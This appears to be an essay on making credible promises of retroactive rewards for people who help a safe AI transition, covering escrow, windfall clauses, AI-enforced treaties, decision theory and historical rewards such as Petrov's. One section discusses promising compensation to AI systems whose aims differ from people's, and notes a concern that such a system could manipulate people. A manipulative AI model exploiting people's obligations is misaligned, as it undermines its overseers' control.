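A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise costly or impossible. The table compares six of them.

| Device | If the payer changes its mind | If the payer goes bankrupt | If new people take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | Safe | Usually safe | Safe |
| Enforceable contract | Safe if the terms are clear | The winner queues with other creditors | Safe if the terms are clear |
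| Statute | Safe until repeal | Depends on taxes | Safe until repeal |
| Foundation with a binding charter | Safe from the donor | Usually safe | Depends on the trustees |
| Insurance | Safe if the policy covers refusal | Safe if the insurer survives | Safe if the policy covers refusal |
| Record of promises kept | Safe while the payer wants to make more | No help | Little help |

Escrow makes the promise more believable if unspent money goes to an unrelated charity rather than back to the foundation. If the money returns to the foundation whenever the judges find no worthy winner, the foundation still gains $10 million by choosing strict judges or by arguing that the researcher doesn't qualify. Sending it to the charity removes this temptation from the two-step game, and it costs the foundation nothing if it meant to pay.

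Courts will sometimes enforce a promise to the whole world. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and advertised that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show that it was sincere. When a customer named Carlill caught influenza, the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. The foundation's offer to anyone "whose conduct made the transition markedly safer" is much vaguer, and a court might not know what it meant. The foundation could promise to pay whatever a named panel decides, since a court can establish what the panel decided. It would have to make this promise before the researcher resigns, because courts usually treat a promise to reward something already done as a gift that the giver may withdraw.

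A statute protects people from a change of officials because repealing it takes a public vote. The SEC's awards are unusually secure because the law sets a minimum share and the money comes from offenders' penalties. Congress had no such source of money in 1780. Even a good statute lasts only as long as later legislators allow, and a promise that runs until 2040, like the proposed medical prizes, would have to outlast at least six congressional elections.

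Foundations can keep promises for a very long time. Alfred Nobel left most of his fortune for prizes, which were first awarded in 1901 after his executors overcame his relatives' objections. People who never met him still award them. But trustees can stop giving rewards and fund something else if their charter only tells them to "reduce the risks of AI", rather than requiring them to spend half the income on rewards for past work. Even with that requirement, they still choose the winners. A disappointed researcher usually has no right to sue them, so enforcement falls to a state attorney general with many other charities to supervise.

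The foundation could also pay an insurer to guarantee the reward. If the foundation refused to pay, the insurer would pay the researcher and then sue the foundation, which it could do more easily than the researcher could. If the insurer saw a 2 per cent chance each year that the promise would fail, the chance over ten years would be about 18 per cent, so guaranteeing $10 million would cost at least $1.8 million, before interest and the insurer's profit. Researchers could also use the price to judge the promise, because it would reflect the opinion of someone with money at stake. However, an insurer couldn't safely guarantee thousands of such promises, because a disorderly transition might make them all fail in the same year.

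A record of smaller promises kept is the cheapest device, and a new funder can start building one tomorrow. Suppose that after each promise there is a chance p that the foundation will want to make another like it, worth $40 million to it each time. Breaking today's promise saves $10 million but loses all the later ones, which are worth

$40 million × p ÷ (1 − p)

on average. The foundation does better to pay if p is above one in five. That is an easy test to pass in most years. Unfortunately the largest rewards for the AI transition would fall due when it was over, and by then the foundation might have no further use for anyone's trust. A funder that has paid 50 prizes of $10,000 has shown that it is competent and reasonably honest, but it has never faced a $10 million temptation. Optimism paid for several years before it paused its rewards.

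A modest sum in escrow can be a stronger incentive than a larger promise with no money set aside. In the earlier example, a two-year prize of $2 million in escrow would be worth about $670,000 today, which is more than the researcher would lose and more than the original $10 million pledge is worth.

### A company's pledge to share its windfall

A Windfall Clause is an AI company's pledge to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI. Suppose a company pledges half of its yearly profit above a threshold of 1 per cent of world output, which is about $1.1 trillion. No company earns that much today. One that earned $3.3 trillion would owe $1.1 trillion that year, enough to pay for every reward seriously proposed for the transition except a share of the galaxy. If the company's directors see a one in a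 thousand chance of such a year, the pledge's expected cost for that year is about $1.1 billion, so they may be willing to sign early.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use a model of a race between AI companies to examine whether they would sign and whether they would later want to leave. Each company decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest one wins, and its level of safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster in which every company gets nothing. The leader chooses

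safety = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the leader's head start, as a fraction of the speed that complete safety would cost, and e is the fraction of the prize's value that a company loses if a rival wins. Companies that hate losing cut safety further to stay in front.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose instead that every company pledges 65 per cent of the prize to good causes, and values each dollar given to them as much as 80 cents kept for itself. Winning is then worth 87 to the winner, down from 100. Losing is worth about 70 to a loser, up from 50, because most of the prize goes to causes it also cares about. A loser now gets only a fifth less than the winner, so e falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses complete safety.

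The clause has this effect only if the companies expect the winner to pay. The table extends the example to a clause they half believe.

| Chance that the winner pays | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40 |
| 50% | 55% | 52 |
| 100% | 100% | 87 |

In this example, the leader more than doubles its expected value by making a pledge that everyone believes. It would gain from some pledge of this kind as long as it valued a donated dollar at more than about 29 cents, so some of the money could go to causes it doesn't much like, perhaps even rewards for former employees who had delayed its products. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when there are more competitors or when the competitors are closer together, which is when the race is most dangerous. They also suggest that the clause should bind nobody until every competitor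 has signed. That would answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone, but it would also let any one company block the agreement.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to leave the clause as they learned who was ahead, so they call it a highly credible policy. But their calculation covers only the time before the race ends. Afterwards, in the example, the winner has a safe AI system and can keep 100 by breaking its pledge or 87 by honouring it. This is the same problem the researcher faced, but with a far richer payer. Bova and colleagues acknowledge part of it, citing O'Keefe's warning that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They add that companies have a strong incentive to find ways of binding themselves, but leave it to others to work out how.

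Even an ordinary court would have trouble enforcing a badly drafted clause. The company could move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, or spend them on new data centres so that no profit remained. Shareholders might argue that the directors had no right to give so much away. The future beneficiaries couldn't sue if the contract named none of them, so the contract should make an independent foundation a party and give it the right to inspect the company's accounts.

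A company could avoid some of these difficulties by handing over shares now. A share is a claim on future profits, but it already exists and a trustee can hold it. If the company wins the race, the shares rise in value and nobody has to ask the company for payment. Anthropic's fund for the public benefit could work like this if outsiders controlled it. Shares cost the company more today than a windfall pledge, because they have value even if the windfall never comes. Options that pay only after a very large rise in the share price would be cheaper and closer to the original idea.

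### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

A promise of rewards is easiest to agree on while no one knows who will have to pay. If five companies have equal chances of controlling most of the wealth after the transition, a promise that the winner will give 1 per cent to people who helped costs each of them 0.2 per cent on average. If they waited until one had won, that company would have to pay the full 1 per cent, and the other four would have little to bargain with.

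Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines agreements of this kind, mainly through the example of a deal between the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of winning. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both countries value proportional gains equally, so that going from 1 to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both fifty times as much. The gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead, and disappears once that side has won.

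No court could enforce such a treaty, so Forethought considers how advanced AI might. Both countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, as long as neither could win in a single move. Each could hand some decisions to AI systems designed to carry out the agreement even against their owner's wishes. Or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the agreement. But neither side can easily check what the other's AI system will do, and nobody has tested any of these methods. Forethought is unsure that they would work but is more hopeful than not. A reader of the shorter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, was less hopeful, replying that stronger parties have often broken earlier deals throughout history.

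Courts can enforce private agreements, but only for some kinds of future wealth. If governments auction new resources such as sunlight or stars, people can put today's money in escrow and use it to bid later. If governments give every citizen an equal share, most wealth will arrive as a windfall, which people generally can't pledge beforehand under common law. A donor with $10 million in the bank can therefore make a firmer promise of a retroactive reward than a citizen who expects to own a star.

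The same analysis gives a serious reason not to make every promise unbreakable. People may commit enormous resources before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and many quickly sold them for trivial sums, which helped a few insiders become very rich. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand an agreement, capping what they can commit at perhaps 10 per cent of their future resources, and letting a later court or AI system cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when made. It also favours starting with a few of the most promising kinds of deal.

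Each way out of a promise of rewards makes the promise less believable. If a future AI judge can cancel the foundation's pledge as unwise, the researcher has to guess what that judge will think of whistleblowers. A limit on the reward's size does less damage, because the researcher knows it in advance. A payer could therefore make small promises very hard to break and leave large ones open to revision. It could also let judges withhold a reward if there was fraud or if harm came to light later, but forbid canceling one merely because the payer regrets the cost.

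### Promises to AI systems

Since at least 2023, researchers have worked on the same problem for promises made to AI systems. People would promise to compensate a system later if it behaved safely and usefully now, even if its aims differed from theirs. An AI system can't sue, so *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests that the company sign enforceable contracts with people the system trusts. Those people would promise the system, without any legal force, to spend the money as it wished. The sixteen suggested names include Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka. One commenter wanted an escrow agent to hold the money so that these people weren't tempted to keep it, and another described an earlier plan for a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI systems. Nardo expects most of the credibility to come from the habits of particular people rather than from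 legal or technical devices, and would donate $100 to charity at an AI system's request to set a precedent. The company controls much of what an AI system sees, so it could invent the contract, the trustees and the donation, which is a difficulty the human researcher doesn't face. Another commenter objected to the whole approach because a manipulative system could exploit people's sense of obligation, and several wanted any large payment to wait until the danger had passed.

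## Would the future reward people without a promise?

If a promise is so hard to enforce, it matters whether people would be rewarded without one. Oliver Habryka expects they would be, and intends to spend some of his own resources on rewarding them. In an online discussion about planning for retirement when AGI may come first, he gave about a 70 per cent chance that, if the transition goes well, future civilisations will spend a decent amount on rewarding people who helped.

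Thomas Kwa was pessimistic. He argued that large material rewards for past service have been rare, and posted a list of examples by the AI model Claude, in which great scientists got statues and Thomas Jefferson died in debt. He also argued that an unpromised reward for a one-off deed changes behaviour only if both the people who would pay it and the people who would earn it believe in it, as they believe in property rights. Kwa thought this shared belief might develop eventually but was far from guaranteed.

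Habryka didn't say how much any one person would get, whereas the foundation has named a sum. Suppose the researcher with the faulty test puts the chance of payment at 70 per cent and keeps the other figures from the earlier example. The reward would then have to be about $5.3 million to make up for losing $500,000. The foundation would have to promise $12.4 million, because the researcher sees only a 30 per cent chance that it will be able to pay and will do so.

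### One-off deeds

Habryka replied to Kwa that people reward finished work all the time and that prizes are a normal way of giving out status. He thought most people would find a boss "mildly sociopathic" for refusing to reward excellent work because it was a one-off. He agreed that monetary rewards are rarer. Another participant knew of no workplace that rewards good work after the employee has left. Kwa added that employers keep their promises partly to protect their reputation. He thought the comparison would hold only if the US government had already announced that it would award galaxies to people who did a lot of good.

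Part of this disagreement is about how people behave when they will never deal with each other again. Suppose two traders know they will do business exactly ten times. If each cheats whenever there is nothing left to lose, both will cheat in the tenth deal. Neither then has a reason to be honest in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Habryka pointed out that real people don't behave like this, and he would bet that most feel strongly that they shouldn't cheat even in the last deal. Someone answered that people have this norm because being trustworthy is useful. The norm may not extend to paying people for things they did before there was any deal.

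### A ride out of the desert

Habryka also expects that much smarter people will see paying as rational. His argument comes from Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Parfit introduced the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a version with numbers in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

You are dying in a desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you are lying. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1 million. When you reach the city, should you pay?

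Followers of causal decision theory choose the act with the best effects. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so they keep the $1,000. Followers of evidential decision theory choose the act that they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. They also keep the money, because they already know that they are safe and would learn from paying only that they were $1,000 poorer. But followers of either theory can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so they can't honestly say that they will pay, and the driver leaves them there.

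Under functional decision theory, you consider what would happen if your way of making decisions led to a different conclusion. The driver has a model of how you decide, so her prediction and your choice match, much as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If your reasoning led you to refuse to pay in the city, she would have predicted that in the desert, and you would never have reached the city. So under this theory, you should pay.

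Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in the 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the same answer through different reasoning. Under this theory, you work out the best policy across all the situations you might face, then follow it in whichever situation arises. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains that the best policy includes paying on arrival, and that seeing the city doesn't change that policy.

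People who would pay have an expected loss of about $11,000, mostly from the 1 per cent chance that the driver misjudges them, compared with $990,000 for people who wouldn't pay. Even if the driver read faces correctly only 51 per cent of the time, it would be slightly better to be someone who pays.

Many philosophers would reply that some situations make people rich for choosing irrationally, but the choice is still irrational. Wolfgang Schwarz describes this standard view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to avoid the dispute, which is to think of paying as cooperating with your past self, who needed you to pay. This doesn't require a new theory of rational choice.

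### Predicting people who don't exist yet

In Habryka's use of the problem, the researcher is the driver, who helps first, and the future civilisation is the hitchhiker, who reaches safety and must then decide whether to pay. The researcher has less evidence than the driver in the original problem, who can study the hitchhiker's face. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) likens this kind of prediction to judging people by their reputation, but a civilisation that doesn't exist yet has no reputation. The researcher doesn't know who will govern it, what they will value, or how much they will leave to AI systems.

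This matters to the payer too. Suppose each person's help is worth $50 million to the future civilisation and the reward is $10 million. The civilisation benefits from being one that pays only if enough people help because they foresee the reward. The table uses invented figures to show the civilisation's average gain per person in a position to help.

| How well people foresee payment | Help if it will come | Help if it won't | Civilisation's gain from paying |
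|---|---|---|---|
| As well as the driver | 99% | 1% | $39.1 million |
| Fairly well | 50% | 30% | $5 million |
| Hardly at all | 42% | 40% | −$3.2 million |
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | −$4 million |

In the last row, the reward goes entirely to people who would have helped anyway. In the third row, paying would be worthwhile if each person's help were worth more than $210 million, which is easy to imagine if the help made everyone's survival more likely. So a civilisation following functional decision theory might pay even though the prospect of payment had changed the minds of only two people in a hundred.

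One of Habryka's critics similarly objected that even if causal decision theory is wrong, rewards after the fact might give people living before the transition practically no incentive under the right theory. Nobody can yet calculate how much incentive they would give. Functional decision theory requires people to reason about what would follow if a fixed procedure had given a different answer, and *Functional Decision Theory* admits that there is no satisfactory account of how to do that. Wei Dai has since listed as unsolved the related problem of how humans, who can't inspect their own minds as a programmer inspects code, should reason about such connections.

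Habryka thought it possible but pretty unlikely that the incentive would be practically zero. The same critic had already argued that today's decision theories may be wrong, and that being intelligent doesn't make someone good at philosophy, since millions of very clever people have no interest in such theories. Habryka answered that doubts about today's theories are a reason to expect much smarter people to do better. He may well be right about the distant future, but that doesn't help the researcher much. She has to know whether she'll be rewarded before she resigns, just as the driver has to know what the hitchhiker will do before opening the door. If she is deciding in 2026, she can't use a theory that someone discovers in 2040.

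The prediction may be easier if the transition comes soon. If it is over within ten years, most of the people deciding whether to pay will be people alive today. The researcher can then ask how such people usually treat those who have helped them, which requires no new decision theory.

### Gratitude and its limits

People often reward a past kindness because they are grateful or because it seems fair. Habryka has argued elsewhere that the advantages of cooperation gave people deep instincts for justice, and that these instincts have a decent chance of lasting. They could lead a future society to reward past help even if nobody in it knew of Parfit's work.

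Rewards can also benefit the payer later. Two centuries ago, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham asked why anyone should pay for a service they had already received without promising anything. He answered that the payment encourages other people to perform other services. For example, a government that will need more inventors has good reason to reward past inventors generously.

After a safe transition, this reason might be weak. If AI systems do nearly all the work and guard against most dangers, the future society may not need another researcher to resign over a faulty test. It would then have to reward people out of gratitude, or because it accepted something like Habryka's decision theory.

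These two motives also lead to rewarding different people. A payer who wants to have influenced the past gains most from rewarding those who acted in the hope of a reward, because only they could have been swayed by it. Grateful people usually prefer to reward someone who expected nothing. The researcher who calculates the value of a future reward before resigning is therefore the kind of person the theory is meant to reach, but a grateful public may be less willing to reward them.

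### Who got paid

The table lists some people who did a great service without a promise of the reward they, or their families, later received or sought.

| Who helped | When the money came | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination in 1798 | 1802 and 1807 | £30,000 |
| People who sheltered Jews during the Holocaust | From the late 1980s | About $12,800 each on average |
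| Vasili Arkhipov, who opposed a nuclear launch in 1962 | 2017 | $50,000, to his family |
| Stanislav Petrov, who reported a false alarm in 1983 | 2018 | $50,000, to his family |
| William Morton, who demonstrated ether anaesthesia in 1846 | Never | Nothing of a proposed $100,000 |

Jenner did best. Parliament had already granted him £10,000 when it considered a second reward in 1807, according to Hansard, the record of its debates. The Chancellor of the Exchequer proposed another £10,000 but admitted that it was very hard to find a standard for the sum. One member said that vaccination deserved at least as much as the £20,000 Parliament had promised for a way to find longitude. That comparison helped to set the sum, and the House chose £20,000 by 60 votes to 47.

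Some of the money only repaid Jenner's costs. One member of Parliament said that Jenner had spent more than the first grant on spreading his discovery, and another said that he had lost his medical practice in Gloucester and Cheltenham because of it. Bentham thought the payments were closer to compensation than to a reward in proportion to the service. Jenner was also alive, famous and supported by friends in Parliament. A researcher who quietly stops a dangerous release might have none of these advantages.

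Morton had influential supporters too, including the surgeon who had operated on his patient. But Charles Jackson and Horace Wells also claimed the discovery, and later Crawford Long did too. A committee of Congress agreed that whoever discovered anaesthesia deserved the highest reward, and that it was Morton, Jackson or Wells, but couldn't agree on which. The Wood Library-Museum of Anesthesiology's *Petition to the United States Congress* describes how the matter passed from committee to committee until Congress adjourned in March 1853. Morton had spent enormous sums defending his claim, but Congress paid none of the claimants, despite widespread gratitude for the discovery.

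The people who sheltered Jews risked their lives, and often those of their families. The Jewish Foundation for the Righteous began in 1986 to repay what it calls a debt of gratitude to them, and it sends regular payments to rescuers who are old and in need. Their number rose from eight in the late 1980s to 1,850 in 2003, and had fallen to 62 by June 2026, according to the foundation's *Rescuer Support Program*. Two of the 62 live in Russia, where sanctions prevent the foundation from sending money.

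The foundation has given $46 million to about 3,600 people, according to JNS's *Jewish group sending $380,000 to Righteous Gentiles amid holidays*. In December 2025 each rescuer was due to receive $6,000, which included a Christmas gift and the usual $2,000 for four months. This is a lot of money for someone who can't afford heating or medicine. But someone who was 40 in 1943 would have been 83 when the foundation started, and many rescuers must have died before then. The payments also depend on need, so a rescuer who had prospered would get nothing from this programme, however many people they had saved.

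### An award for unsung heroes

The Future of Life Award comes closer to what Habryka has in mind, because it honours people who made the world much better but got little recognition at the time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, gives each winner $50,000. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute and Skype. The institute's *Future of Life Award* lists 24 winners from 2017 to 2024.

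Arkhipov was the first to receive the award. During the Cuban Missile Crisis he was an officer on a Soviet submarine when American ships began dropping small depth charges to make it surface. The captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required the consent of three officers. Arkhipov refused and talked him into surfacing. *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored* (Davey, 2017) reports that his daughter and grandson accepted the award. His daughter said he had always thought he simply did what he had to do.

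Petrov's daughter collected his award the year after he died. She only learned what he had done in 1998, when a German journalist contacted the family, and her mother may never have known, according to Tegmark (2018), in *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*. Petrov used to say he was only doing his job. Neither man seems to have needed the prospect of a reward, and both died before they could receive this one.

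The sums are tiny compared with the value of the service. One cent from everyone alive today would come to about $80 million, 1,600 times what Petrov's family received, and most people would probably agree that he deserved a cent. But rewarding someone for a public good has the same free-rider problem as providing one, because everyone can be glad that Petrov's family got something while leaving somebody else to pay, in this case one rich donor.

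Tallinn also gave a reason that concerned the future. When Arkhipov's family received the award, he said that new technologies could be even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that the world would badly need more people like Arkhipov. This is Bentham's argument, and it is strongest while the danger lasts. The 2024 winners included Steve Omohundro, honoured for early work on AI safety, so people in the field can already hope for a prize that no one promised them. The $50,000 prize would replace a tenth of what the researcher loses by resigning.

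A handful of cases can't show how often societies reward their benefactors. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that people know about Petrov and Arkhipov only because a few journalists told their stories. There are surely others whom nobody has found. The institute pays $3,000 to anyone who nominates a winner, which gives people a reason to look for them.

Kwa's view of the past seems broadly right. Honour is a far more common reward than money, partly because it costs little and partly because a country can put up a statue to someone who died a century ago. Habryka himself thinks that how people give out status is a better guide to the future than how they give out money. Victorious commanders were an exception, since they often received wealth and titles, but such rewards usually went to people the ruler already knew and might need again.

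But no past society had the resources that a civilisation might have after a good transition. The Continental Congress failed its officers partly because it had no money. A society with a thousand times today's wealth could give Petrov's family $50 million as easily as a donor gave it $50,000. And if people lived much longer, a reward that came 55 years later could still go to them rather than to their children. The past is therefore better evidence about people's willingness to pay than about how much they would give if it cost them almost nothing.

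### What a promise adds

In Parfit's own version of the desert problem, the stranded person promises the driver a great reward. The driver knows what he is offering and what she has to do for it, so she has to judge only whether he means it. The researcher waiting for an unpromised reward doesn't know its size, or whether the people giving it will see a resignation as courage or as desertion. A promise can specify both the reward and what earns it. With a promise, the two sides also don't need to share a theory of rational choice, at least if the money is in escrow, because a trustee will release it whatever the payer has come to believe.

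A promise would also make future rewards easier to sell. Kwa offered to sell Habryka shares in any prizes Kwa might win, if Habryka thought they would come to at least 1 per cent of the value of the good Kwa does. Kwa doubted that they could agree on a price, because money is so useful before the transition. An investor in an impact certificate can ask a named funder what it plans to buy, while a buyer of Kwa's shares would be betting that strangers will be grateful enough to reward him.

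Bentham noticed one advantage of unpromised rewards. A habit of generosity encourages people to do useful things that nobody thought of in advance, not only the services named in a promise. A foundation could get some of this benefit by promising money for good conduct in general and letting a panel choose the winners, but a vaguer promise gives researchers less to rely on.

People who share Habryka's expectation could make it more useful by writing down now what share of their future wealth they plan to give, and for what kinds of help. A private person's statement would carry less weight than the offer Kwa wants from an AI company or a country, and it would be hard to enforce. But the researcher could meet the person who wrote it, ask how they had treated people who helped them before, and judge, as the driver in the desert had to, whether they would pay.
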